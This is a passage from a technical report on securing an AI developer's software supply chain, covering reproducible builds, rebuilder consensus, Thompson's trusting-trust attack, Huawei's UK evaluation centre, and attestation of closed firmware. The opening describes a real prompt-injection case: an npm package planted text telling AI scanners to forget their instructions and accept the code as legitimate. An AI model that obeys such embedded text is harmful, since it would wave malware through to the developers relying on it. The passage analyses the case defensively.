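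An attacker can also use prompt injection, which is text written so that a model treats it as an instruction instead of as material to analyse. In late 2025 the security company Koi Security described an npm package, eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, that contained an instruction to forget everything the reader knew and a claim that the code was legitimate. This text did nothing when the program ran, so it was probably meant to influence AI scanners. The eight evasion techniques in the npm study do not include prompt injection, so the scores above do not measure how well the detectors resist it.

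Attackers can also deceive the model more subtly, without giving it instructions. IntelGuard's model considers whether a package's behaviour matches its stated purpose, but the attacker writes that description. Code that uploads a user's files looks appropriate in a package that claims to make backups. Developers can remove comments and documentation before the model sees the code, though names and text inside the program can still mislead it. A safer rule is to let a model's warning stop an update but never let its approval replace a human review. If an attacker then deceives the model, the developer loses a warning, but human reviewers still read the change.

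### Deliberate flaws that look like mistakes

Review works best against code that has no good reason to be there, such as a new installation script, an unexplained network connection or a compiled file without source. An attacker can avoid adding any of these by planting a flaw in ordinary code. For example, a malicious maintainer could leave out one length check in the code that reads a data file, then later supply a file that exploits the omission to take control of the program.

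A detector that looks for malicious behaviour would find nothing to flag in such a change. A careful reviewer might notice the missing check, but would probably report it as a bug because the code contains no evidence of intent. The 213 cases of undefined behaviour in published crates show how easily a planted flaw could be mistaken for an accidental one. AI audits are promising here because they can find a flaw without determining why it is there. But a count of confirmed findings does not show how many flaws the agents missed, so an audit that finds nothing cannot rule out a planted flaw.

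The attacker still has to get the triggering file to the vulnerable program. An air gap makes this harder but not impossible, because developers also bring training data and outside models into the cluster. Reviewers should therefore prioritize code that reads these files, and engineers should run that code without access to the weights wherever they can.

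## Reproducible builds and independent rebuilding

Reviewing source code proves nothing about a compiled file until someone shows that the file was built from that code. Reviewers can compare plain Python text with its repository line by line, but they can't do this with machine code, so the customer has to compile the source again and compare the result with the file it received.

A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source in the same specified environment gets the same file, bit for bit. The customer then only has to compare the digest of their own build with the digest of the vendor's file. If the build is not reproducible, the two files will differ whether or not anyone has tampered with the vendor's, and somebody has to find out why.

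### How to rebuild a package

The Linux distribution Debian continuously rebuilds its own packages and publishes the results. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, describes the system, which works roughly as follows:

1. Debian's build machine compiles a package and writes a .buildinfo file, which lists the exact versions of the compiler and the other packages it used.
2. A separate machine, the rebuilder, downloads the source and installs those same versions into an empty system.
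3. The rebuilder runs the same build instructions.
4. It compares the digest of its result with the digest of the file that Debian distributes.
5. If the digests differ, a program called diffoscope unpacks both files, including any archives inside them, and lists the differences for a person to examine.

A rebuilder should also build each package twice. If the two results differ, a mismatch with the vendor's file is no evidence of tampering. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) ran this check on packages from four registries in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*. Depending on the registry, 93 to 100 percent of the packages produced identical files both times.

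Most publishers outside the Linux distributions do not keep a record like Debian's. Solarin and colleagues therefore distinguish reproducible builds from verifiable ones, for which an outsider can determine the source revision, environment and build instructions from public information. A build that produces the same output every time can still be impossible to verify if nobody outside the project knows which compiler version it used.

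### Why honest builds differ

*Kettle* (2026) lists several common reasons why two honest builds give different files. Each has a known remedy.

| Cause | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the build date into the file | Set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a variable that tells build tools which date to write |
| File order | An archive lists files in whatever order the disk returns them | Sort the names before packing |
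| Paths | The program contains the name of the folder where it was built | Use the same folder, or have the compiler substitute a fixed name |
| Parallel work | Several jobs run at once, and the output follows the order in which they finish | Sort the results before joining them, or run that step as one job |
| Embedded signatures | The file contains a signature that only the vendor can make | Leave the signature out of the comparison, as the Linux distribution Fedora does |
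| Tool versions | A newer tool generates slightly different code | Pin every build tool to an exact version |

A small fault in a packaging tool can affect a whole registry. *SoK* (Pohl, Novák and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 12.2 percent of Python packages came out the same when the researchers varied the build conditions. The figure rose to 98 percent after they changed pip to set file permissions consistently.

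Matching a published file is harder for an outsider. Solarin and colleagues examined 134 packages that failed to match exactly and identified 185 causes. Different versions of build tools or dependencies accounted for 47. In another 38 cases the project's automated workflow had modified the source before building, and in 28 it had generated files that the rebuild lacked. Timestamps not set to a fixed value caused only 18. Most of these mismatches would disappear if projects recorded what their build services did.

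Some rebuilders remove known differences from both files before comparing them. This saves a lot of work, but an attacker can hide changes in the parts that the comparison ignores. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, warns that it is extremely difficult to show that a difference is harmless when an adversary may have created it.

### Which attacks a rebuild exposes

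A rebuild exposes code added between the source repository and the published file, as happened in the Ultralytics attack and the March attack on LiteLLM. The SolarWinds backdoor was added at the same point, but customers couldn't rebuild Orion because they didn't have its source code.

If the source contains malicious code, the rebuild reproduces it and the digests match. This is true of both an obvious credential stealer and a subtle planted flaw, so rebuilding cannot replace review.

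The result of a rebuild also depends on where the rebuilder gets the source. Anyone who rebuilt xz from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, while a rebuild from the repository would have shown a difference. A rebuilder that reran LiteLLM's altered release process in October would have fetched the source from the same lookalike repository and built the same malware.

Solarin and colleagues avoid this problem by running each registry's standard build command instead of the project's own workflow. When they tested whether replaying the workflow would produce more matches, it improved the outcome for only 5 of 210 packages, so a rebuilder loses little by not replaying it.

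A poisoned build tool is harder to catch by rebuilding, because a rebuilder that installs the vendor's exact tool versions also installs the poisoned one and produces the same malicious file.

### Agreement among several rebuilders

A customer who does not want to rely on one rebuilder can ask several. The rule is to accept a file only if at least k of n independent parties have built it from source and obtained the same digest. An attacker then needs k of them to approve a malicious file. To block a genuine file, the attacker needs to silence or corrupt n − k + 1. With five rebuilders the choices are:

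| Required matches (k) | Rebuilders needed to approve a malicious file | Rebuilders needed to block a genuine file |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Reproducible Builds' *User policies*, notes from a project that promotes the technique, advises against setting k equal to n, because losing a single rebuilder would then stop all updates. If k is more than half of n, two different files built from the same inputs cannot both be approved. A higher k also lengthens the wait for enough rebuilders to publish results, which matters for urgent fixes.

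Suppose an attacker has poisoned the vendor's build and has a 5 percent chance of also controlling any one of the five rebuilders, independently of the others. If the customer requires three matches, the attacker's chance of getting the malicious file approved is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 1 in 860. Now suppose that all five rebuilders start from the same public container image, and that there is a 1 percent chance that the attacker has poisoned the compiler inside it. In that case all five produce the same malicious file and agree with each other. The attacker's overall chance rises to about 0.011, or 1 in 90. Adding more rebuilders cannot bring it below 1 in 100 as long as they all use that image. The percentages are invented, but any shared component sets a floor of this kind.

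Rebuilders often use the vendor's tools because that is the easiest way to match the vendor's digest. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that one tampered program in the tools used to start building a Linux distribution can compromise nearly all of its software. They also showed that rebuilders who start from the same tools will reproduce the compromise exactly.

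Software that enforces a k-of-n rule is still new. *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2025) announced a tool that makes Debian's package installer refuse a file until a chosen number of trusted rebuilders have confirmed it. The tool's documentation (docs.rs, *repro-threshold 0.1.0*) describes it as very experimental. The tool includes a list of packages to accept without confirmation, because nobody can yet assemble a complete Debian system from reproducible packages alone. The rebuilders can also see which packages a user asks about, so an AI developer that wants to keep its cluster's software secret should run its own rebuilders or download results for far more packages than it uses.

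### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

The problem of poisoned build tools is much older than package registries. A compiler is itself compiled by an earlier compiler, and *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explained how an attacker could exploit this.

Thompson altered a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed, so he added a second alteration that put both alterations into the new compiler whenever the compiler compiled its own source. Thompson could then delete them from the source, and every later compiler would still contain them. A customer who used the compromised compiler to rebuild it from the clean source would get the same compromised compiler, with a matching digest. According to Wheeler, Thompson tried this on another group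 at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different origin. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T the second compiler. Write c(s, X) for the file that results from compiling s with compiler X. The test has two stages:

stage 1 = c(s, T)

stage 2 = c(s, stage 1)

The stage 1 file will not match A, because T generates different machine code, but it comes from the same source and so should behave as A is supposed to. When it compiles s, the resulting stage 2 file should therefore be exactly what an honest A would produce from s. If the compiler's publisher built A from its own source, the stage 2 file should match A bit for bit. A never runs during either stage, so any malicious code in it cannot copy itself into the result. A mismatch at stage 2 means that A does not correspond to its source or that one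 of the test's assumptions is false.

The compiler must give consistent output, and T must be able to compile s correctly. T can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code would not interfere with this compilation in the same way as A's. A compiler much older than A is a good candidate if the tester can be sure the old copy is genuine. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives a formal proof and demonstrates the test on four compilers, including one that was deliberately corrupted and GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems.

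A successful test shows only that A matches its source, which may contain malicious code. The basic test also varies only the compiler, while Malka, Sharma and colleagues put their malicious code in a different build tool. Wheeler's remedy is the much larger job of testing all the build tools, and if necessary the whole operating system, by rebuilding them on an unrelated system. Another approach is to shrink the set of programs that everyone has to trust at the start. The Linux distribution Guix has reduced its set to a few hundred bytes, which it uses to build all its other tools from readable source.

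### How much software reproduces

| Sample | Share that matched byte for byte |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release, packages that suit any processor, May 2026 | 98% |
| Debian's security updates, May 2026 | 83% |
| Nix packages, 2017 to 2023 | 69% to 91% |
| Python releases that the tool macaron could rebuild, 2026 | 15% |
| Python releases that the tool oss-rebuild could rebuild, 2026 | 19% |

In May 2026 Debian began keeping new packages out of the collection that will become its next release if they do not reproduce, according to its *bits from the release team*. It also blocks new versions of packages that used to reproduce but no longer do. It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* reports that, of the 24,145 packages that run on any type of processor, 23,731 reproduced at the time and 414 did not. Gevers, a member of the release team, expects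 some exceptions, and older packages that have never reproduced may stay for now.

The lower rate for security updates comes from Levsen's figures for Debian's current stable release. The sample is small, with 15 to 17 failing source packages in each category. Even so, a rebuild appears least likely to confirm the updates that a developer most wants to install quickly.

The largest of these studies concerns Nix, a package manager that treats the whole build environment as part of a package's definition. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of the Nix collection and compared them with the original files. More than 99 percent of the builds finished, and between 69 and 91 percent of the packages in each snapshot matched the originals, except in June 2020, when the rate dropped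 because a change in pip cut the share of matching Python packages to 6 percent. By 2023 that share had reached 98 percent. A developer that accepted only matching files would have had to reject nearly every Python update after the pip change.

The Nix rebuilds took 14,296 hours of build time, or just over a minute per package. At that rate, 2,000 packages would take about 40 hours, so computing time is not the main obstacle. The study's build tools came from the Nix project's own store, so its results show that the builds are consistent but could not have revealed a compromised tool in that store.

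Old software can become impossible to rebuild. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) tested 18,904 old versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. Most of the versions that still built were still reproducible, but others failed to build, mainly because dependencies were missing. A developer who wants to repeat a build years later has to keep copies of every tool and dependency.

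### Python packages and OSS Rebuild

Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, used Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild to try to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular packages that contain only Python code. Macaron rebuilt 68.0 percent of the releases, and 15.4 percent of those rebuilds matched the published file exactly. Oss-rebuild rebuilt 56.5 percent, and 19.1 percent of those matched exactly. Each tool therefore exactly reproduced the published file for only about one in ten releases.

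The failed rebuilds stopped at different points:

| Where the rebuild stopped | Macaron | Oss-rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a usable published file for comparison | not applicable | 29.0% |
| Finding the source repository and commit | 41.9% | 24.6% |
| Working out how to build the package | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Installing build tools and dependencies | 27.7% | 11.9% |
| Running the project's build | 19.9% | 3.4% |
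| Producing the expected file | 1.6% | 23.4% |
| Unclear | 0.1% | 1.7% |

LiteLLM was among the failures. Oss-rebuild could not handle the build tool used for version 1.83.13, and macaron could not obtain the one that a test release of 1.84.0 required. Even a signed record of the source can point a rebuilder to the wrong commit. The provenance attestation for version 1.5.2 of the testing library freezegun named the commit that started the release process, not the later one that updated the version number, so macaron built version 1.5.1 instead.

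Dietrich and White also wrote a program that ignores differences they consider harmless, such as comments, formatting and the name of a trusted build tool. Where they had confirmed that the source matched, the program accepted 60.2 percent of macaron's rebuilds and 78.9 percent of oss-rebuild's. They checked its rules by careful reading rather than formal proof, so a mistake in a rule could let a malicious change through.

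Google runs oss-rebuild as a public service for packages from PyPI, npm and the Rust registry. The service works out a likely build recipe, rebuilds the package, removes differences caused by things like compression settings, and compares the result with the published file (Suozzo, 2025, *Introducing OSS Rebuild*). If the two match, Google publishes a signed attestation with the recipe. Maintainers do not have to do anything, and volunteers can write recipes for packages the automation can't handle. A company can also run its own copy of the service.

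Coverage is the main limit. According to Google's *OSS Rebuild* page, the service rebuilds only the most popular packages. In a test on 600 popular packages, half of them outside Google's supported set, Solarin and colleagues verified 158 with oss-rebuild and 331 with their own system. Their system completed rebuilds for only 49 percent of the PyPI packages without attestations, and 65 percent of those rebuilds matched after it discounted harmless differences.

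With rates this low, a developer cannot treat every unconfirmed Python package as suspicious. It can instead look for changes, as Debian does under its rule. If ten releases of a package have matched and the eleventh does not, someone should find out why before the cluster installs it.

### Comparing with the vendor's file or replacing it

Comparing a rebuild with the vendor's file protects better against a poisoned build than installing the rebuild instead of the vendor's file, because an attacker would have to compromise both the vendor's build service and the developer's and make them produce the same file. But the comparison works only for software that builds reproducibly. For most Python packages, the developer would have to examine the differences by hand or trust a program to dismiss them.

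Replacing the vendor's binaries with the developer's own builds works for any software with available source, and a compromise of the vendor's build service no longer matters. But the developer has to test its own build, and the vendor may decline to support it. All the cluster's software then comes from one internal service, which becomes the obvious target. Wheeler makes this objection to central build services in general, writing that such a service "simply moves the best point of attack".

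The internal build service can still be safer, because the developer controls who can access it and can keep it off the internet. But an attacker who gets in could compromise every program in the cluster at once, and no outside user would notice because nobody else runs those files. RAND's SL5 rule that developers should build software internally makes this service as sensitive as the weights.

The developer can reduce the danger by applying the k-of-n rule to itself. Two build services, with different administrators and build tools from different sources, compile the same source code, and the cluster accepts a file only if the two digests match. This requires reproducible builds, but the developer controls both environments and can fix the usual causes of mismatch. If the two services cannot use different compilers without changing the output, Wheeler's test can at least check the compiler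 they share. When a package also matches the vendor's file, the vendor's build counts as a third, independent build and requires no extra work.

### Machine-learning packages

The Python figures leave out many of the packages that matter most to an AI developer. Dietrich and White excluded 1,731 of their 12,180 releases because those contain compiled parts, which neither tool can build. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild such packages and found that the results matched the published files far less often than rebuilt plain Python packages did.

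This seems to conflict with the experiment Pohl and colleagues describe, in which compiled parts made little difference to how often packages reproduced. But the researchers in that experiment made all the builds themselves, whereas Solarin and colleagues had to guess the publisher's compiler and settings. An AI developer may therefore be able to make its own builds of a compiled package match each other even if it never matches the publisher's file.

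PyTorch shows how much work an independent rebuild takes. To build it for NVIDIA accelerators, a developer needs the source at an exact commit, along with several dozen other projects that the repository includes by reference. The developer also needs fixed versions of Python, a C++ compiler and CUDA, NVIDIA's compilers and libraries for its accelerators. The developer then chooses which generations of accelerator to support and which optional features to include, and each choice changes the output. Compilation can take hours on an ordinary workstation. For every new PyTorch or CUDA version, the developer has to repeat the build and test that training still gives correct results at full speed.

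Even then, important parts come from NVIDIA already compiled.

| Part | Can the developer build it from source? |
|---|---|
| PyTorch's main C++ and Python code | Yes |
| PyTorch's routines for NVIDIA accelerators | Yes, but with NVIDIA's closed compiler tools |
| Triton, which generates accelerator code while a program runs | Yes, though its usual build downloads ready-made compiler components |
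| NCCL, which moves data between accelerators | Yes |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN, which do much of the heavy arithmetic | No |
| Accelerator driver | Only the part that runs in the kernel, and only for newer accelerators |
| Accelerator firmware | No |

The closed compiler tools are the most awkward item, because they process code that the developer has reviewed. Diverse double-compiling requires the compiler's source, so a customer cannot use it to test these tools. Clang, an open-source compiler, can handle the first stage of compilation for much CUDA code, but finally translating it into the accelerator's machine code still requires an NVIDIA program.

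AMD publishes the source of most of its equivalent software, including the compiler and the main mathematical libraries, so its customers can rebuild much more than NVIDIA's can. AMD's firmware is still closed. On an NVIDIA cluster, a developer can meet RAND's SL5 rule only by accepting NVIDIA as an extremely reliable source.

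## Closed software that customers cannot rebuild, and the UK's Huawei evaluation centre

Some vendors let a government or a large customer read their unpublished source code. The best-documented attempt to check a vendor's products this way is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone and broadband network equipment, opened the centre in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government, which wanted to reduce the risks of having that equipment in national networks.

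### Who ran the centre and what it could examine

Huawei owned and paid for the centre (Capacity Media, *Try harder disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*), but the UK's intelligence community vetted its staff of about 40. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products the staff examined.

In 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned whether Huawei's UK evaluation centre could be independent of the company's headquarters. According to the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the committee wanted GCHQ to employ the centre's staff, or at least wanted stronger oversight. The government set up an Oversight Board the next year. The head of the NCSC later chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year, and the board was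 satisfied with the results.

The centre's staff could read source code, test equipment and build working copies of operators' networks. In 2018 they evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and missing length checks in code that anyone on the network could reach.

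### Why the centre could not link source to product

In 2011 the centre first tried to confirm that equipment in Britain ran software built from the source code it had read, and could not. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) later explained that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only the source code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised the complete source code and the tools and settings for building it. It delivered the source code in 2017, ahead of schedule, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) notes that every new package contained more code than the old one.

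Even with the complete source code, the centre could not reproduce Huawei's software. The NCSC and the centre asked Huawei to analyse four products, and after a lot of work on all sides, one built repeatably. No British operator could install that version because it depended on versions of other software that their networks did not use.

The centre then examined Huawei's build process and found several causes:

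- Build machines did not start clean. Many contained unrelated source code and files left over from earlier builds.
- Some compilers were long out of support and gave different output each time.
- Components with the same version number could contain significantly different code.
- Some components went back to an older version when the product moved to a newer one.

The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused any of these defects, but the defects would still have helped an attacker hide a malicious change. The Oversight Board concluded that nobody could be confident that the source code the centre had read was the code used to build the software in British networks.

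By the end of 2019 the centre had successfully checked eight product builds. The Oversight Board was pleased but doubted that this would last, because Huawei was still producing each matching build as "a bespoke project" rather than through its normal build process. Huawei supplied eight qualifying builds in 2020 and promised matching builds for all officially released network products it sold in Britain from December 2020.

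The rebuilt files could differ from the released ones, as long as someone could explain the differences. *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure from Huawei's side. Huawei gives the auditors a virtual machine that contains the source code, the compilers and a document explaining every expected difference. The auditors build the product and compare it with the release. To reduce differences, Huawei's tools intercept requests for values that vary between builds, such as random numbers, and return a fixed value. Some differences, such as digital signatures, have to remain. In three large Huawei systems, the share of files that passed rose from under half to 100 percent.

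Most of the paper's authors worked for Huawei, and the paper omits the main toolkit's name as confidential. The auditors use the vendor's compilers, so the procedure would not detect a compiler that had been tampered with.

### Old components inside new products

The centre also found that Huawei had poor control over the third-party software in its products. One version of its 4G base station software contained 70 complete copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies. A later version had only 6 complete copies, but some of its code still appeared vulnerable to 10 publicly known OpenSSL flaws, the oldest from 2006.

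An AI developer could have the same problem with closed firmware. Its engineers might update OpenSSL on every server within a day while an old copy remained inside a network switch, where they could neither see nor replace it.

Huawei also used another company's operating system that was due to lose mainstream support in 2020, although many of the products containing it were meant to last longer. All programs on that system shared one area of memory, so a flaw in any of them could expose the rest. By the end of 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected circuit boards. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), they dealt with another 35 percent in 2020, and 23 percent reached the end of their supported life, which left 25 percent still to be updated or replaced.

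Huawei's fixes needed checking too. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and Huawei patched them on time. But the patch added a command that switched off the product's extra layers of protection.

### How the board's confidence changed

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) still gave a favourable overall judgement, which the board lowered a year later.

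| Report | Year examined | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2016 | Risks to national security sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | 2017 | Only limited assurance |
| 2019 | 2018 | Only limited assurance; no material progress; future products will be difficult to manage |
| 2020 | 2019 | Only limited assurance; eight builds verified, but no sign of lasting change |
| 2021 | 2020 | Good progress on known faults; no overall improvement in quality |

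The board's confidence dropped in 2018 because it had learned more about how Huawei built its software. The drop does not mean that the equipment had suddenly become less safe.

Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) and announced a company-wide improvement programme with an initial budget of $2 billion. Like the board, it argued that finding these problems showed that the centre was working. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, covered in ITPro's *Revealed*, Huawei warned that measurable results would take three to five years. A year into the programme, the board had seen neither a credible plan nor a reasonable allocation of the money.

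In 2021, Huawei said it was the only vendor that operated under such a centre. Without similar reports on its competitors, outsiders cannot tell how unusual Huawei's problems were.

### What became of the centre

American trade restrictions disrupted the arrangement from May 2019. They delayed the centre's purchases of test equipment. To escape them, the centre moved in November 2020 to a separate company, still owned by Huawei. Huawei had also begun to replace American parts in its products, so the centre had to analyse new hardware. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared it could no longer provide sufficient assurance about them.

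The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced orders for 35 operators to remove Huawei from public 5G networks by the end of 2027. In January 2026, Tarre's *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* reported that the removal was taking longer than expected. The 2021 annual report appears to be the last one the government released. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* attributes the decision to withhold the next one to a minister and adds that the centre was still operating.

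Britain may extend its powers over vendors to the data centres that house AI clusters. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that the government proposed powers in August that would let ministers order data centres and other critical businesses to stop using a vendor's products, without naming the vendor in public.

### What an AI developer can learn from it

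Access to source code gives a customer limited assurance unless the customer can show that the code produces the software it is running. After ten years, the centre still could not do this routinely, even with a dedicated laboratory, vetted experts and a vendor that mostly cooperated. An AI developer negotiating access to a chip maker's source code should therefore also ask for the complete build environment and permission to compile the code on its own machines. It should test whether it can reproduce one product's software this way before paying people to read millions of lines of code.

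A chip maker with an orderly build process might pass such a test much sooner than Huawei did. The NCSC considered the link between source and product a normal by-product of good engineering.

The developer would still struggle to keep up with updates. With 38 staff, the centre completed about one product evaluation per employee in 2018, and the NCSC aimed to have each relevant product examined at least once every two years. NVIDIA alone publishes driver security fixes several times a year, so a similar laboratory would have to focus on what changed between releases.

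Trusted hardware may eventually reduce the need to rebuild. In *Attestable builds*, Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) propose compiling the software inside a protected area of a processor, which then produces signed evidence linking the source to the finished file. A vendor could let an inspector read the source and could give the evidence to all its customers, though the customers would have to trust the processor's maker.

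### The closed parts of an AI cluster

For most closed components, customers have no source access at all.

| Component | What it can do | Public source |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator firmware | Starts the chip and manages its memory | Generally none |
| Accelerator libraries | Run inside the programs that hold the weights | None for NVIDIA's main libraries |
| Network card and switch firmware | Handles all traffic between machines; a card can also read and write a server's memory directly | Usually none, though some switches run an open operating system above the firmware |
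| Management controller (a small computer that lets staff operate a server remotely) | Can restart the server or replace its firmware, even when the server is off | Sometimes; OpenBMC is an open version, but many vendors add closed parts |
| Processor microcode (changeable instructions inside the processor) | Alters how the processor carries out commands | None from Intel or AMD |

NVIDIA's driver is partly open. In May 2022 the company published the source of its Linux kernel modules, the parts of the driver that run inside the kernel. These open modules support accelerators from the Turing generation of 2018 onwards, and are the only kernel modules NVIDIA offers for Blackwell.

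| Part of the driver | Public source? |
|---|---|
| Kernel modules, including those for shared memory, displays and direct transfers to network cards | Yes |
| Firmware for the control processor on the accelerator | No |
| libcuda, the library through which programs send work to the accelerator | No |
| The compiler that prepares accelerator code while a program runs | No |
| The monitoring library and its command-line tool | No |

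A developer can read the kernel modules, compile them with its own tools and sign the result itself. This is valuable because a malicious kernel module could take over the whole server. But newer NVIDIA drivers leave much of the work to the control processor, whose closed firmware can reach the accelerator's memory while the weights are in it.

The open and closed parts must also come from the same driver release, so a developer that needs a fix in the kernel modules would normally have to accept new firmware and libraries too. If the fix is small, the developer's engineers may be able to copy it into the older modules and rebuild only those.

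### Checking signatures and comparing digests

A developer can check the vendor's signature on a closed file to rule out changes made after signing. It can also compare the file's digest with the digests of the copies other customers received, since a mismatch could reveal a malicious version made for one target. This comparison would not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because thousands of customers received the same poisoned releases.

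The device has to check signatures correctly as well. In 2025 Google's researchers disclosed that several generations of AMD processors verified microcode with a key that was meant to be secret but was an example published in a NIST document. Anyone with administrator rights on a server could use it to create microcode that the processor would accept as AMD's. AMD's fix was another closed update that customers had to install.

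### Comparing successive binaries

Without the source code, analysts can compare the machine code of two releases. A program such as BinDiff divides each file into functions and matches them across the releases by their structure and the functions they call. It then lists the functions that are new or different, and an analyst checks whether the vendor's release notes explain them.

Comparing a new release with an earlier one can work well against a clumsy addition. The SolarWinds backdoor was in a type of program file that tools can convert back into fairly readable code, so a comparison with an earlier Orion release would have shown new code that contacted the internet. An analyst might still have accepted it, because the attackers had named it after a real Orion feature that sent usage data to SolarWinds.

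A new compiler version can change thousands of functions at once without changing what the program does. In *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds* (2024), Dietrich, White and colleagues found many such harmless differences in Java components that Google, Oracle and Red Hat had each built from the same source. Converting the files into readable instructions can often show that two builds are equivalent. Drivers and firmware are harder to compare because they are optimised machine code, which loses most of the structure of its source, while Java files keep much of it.

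Analysts also need a file they can read, but Intel encrypts its microcode and some vendors encrypt their firmware. Even with a readable file, analysts who compare releases must assume that the older one is clean, because a backdoor present since the vendor's first release would not show up as a change.

### Measured boot and attestation

Measured boot records which software a machine loads as it starts. Before each component runs, the previous one calculates its digest and adds it to a register in a security chip. If H is a hash function, the register changes as follows:

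new value = H(old value followed by H(component))

The register's final value depends on every component and on their order. Software can add to it but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program that starts late in the sequence cannot erase its own record.

In attestation, another machine, called the verifier, requests this record and sends a random number. The security chip signs that number together with its register values. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the register values with a list of expected ones, called reference values. NVIDIA's accelerators since the Hopper generation can produce a similar signed report about their own firmware.

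These checks can reveal that an intruder has replaced the firmware or put back an old version with a known flaw, and they can confirm that an update reached every machine. But if the vendor's own release is poisoned, its reference values match the poisoned firmware, so every machine running it passes.

A developer can reduce its dependence on the vendor by recording its own reference values from test machines and changing them only after it approves an update. It can also run the verifier itself, and must do so in an air-gapped cluster because the machines cannot reach the vendor's online service. Staff then have to bring in the vendor's lists of revoked certificates by hand.

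The customer's remaining dependence on the manufacturer is built into the hardware. The manufacturer installs the secret key used to sign the report and vouches for that key with a certificate. It also writes the first code that runs, which measures everything loaded after it. An attacker who controls that code can make it report the digest of clean firmware while loading something else.

Attackers may also be able to steal the signing keys. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems using inexpensive equipment placed between a server's processor and its memory. With these keys they could forge attestation reports, and they also undermined NVIDIA's attestation. The attack requires physical access to a machine, so guards and locked racks are a good defence for a cluster that holds model weights. The risk is greater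 for a developer that relies on attestation to trust servers in someone else's building.

### Testing how a component behaves

Engineers can install the old and new versions on identical test machines, give both the same work, and compare their network traffic, file access and memory use. A driver on an isolated machine has little reason to look up internet addresses, so any attempt would be worth investigating. Engineers should capture traffic with separate equipment, because malicious firmware could hide its traffic from the machine it runs on.

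Testing cannot show what a component will do under conditions that nobody tried. The Huawei reports give an example involving ordinary faults. Huawei tested some builds in the exact configuration that an operator planned to use, and the NCSC warned that this improved reliability in that configuration but could hide serious problems that would appear when the configuration changed or someone attacked the product. Engineers should therefore vary the date, the workload and the machine's apparent identity during tests, which may also trigger malicious code that activates only on a particular target.

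### Removing components and updating less often

It is safest to leave out closed components that the cluster does not need. A training server does not need NVIDIA's display modules, and it may not need wireless hardware or the ability to boot from a network. Developers usually cannot trim the firmware itself, because a changed file would no longer match the vendor's signature.

For the software that remains, many vendors offer long-support branches, which receive fixes but few new features. NVIDIA supports its long-term data-centre driver branches for three years, compared with one year for an ordinary production branch. Updates on a long-support branch tend to be smaller and easier to compare. Customers still have to install every security fix, and a poisoned fix can arrive through the branch. New accelerators may also need a newer branch.

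Before buying hardware, a developer should compare when support ends with how long it plans to use the hardware. If it leaves this until later, the only remedy may be to replace equipment, as the example of Huawei's operating system shows.

### Designing for a hostile component

All these checks can miss a well-made backdoor, so the developer should also limit what a malicious component could reach. A server's IOMMU, a hardware unit, can restrict which parts of main memory each attached device may read or write. If machines encrypt data before it gets to the network card, malicious firmware in the card or a switch cannot read it. Encryption can slow training, because accelerators constantly exchange large amounts of data.

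Management controllers belong on a separate network that only a few administrators can reach. In 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw that let them skip the login in AMI's widely used controller software. The separation protects controllers while the developer examines the fix.

The developer cannot keep accelerator firmware away from the weights in this way, because the accelerator has to use them in readable form. Instead, the developer has to control what leaves the accelerator, for example with a hardware limit on outbound data like the one in the draft SL5 standard.

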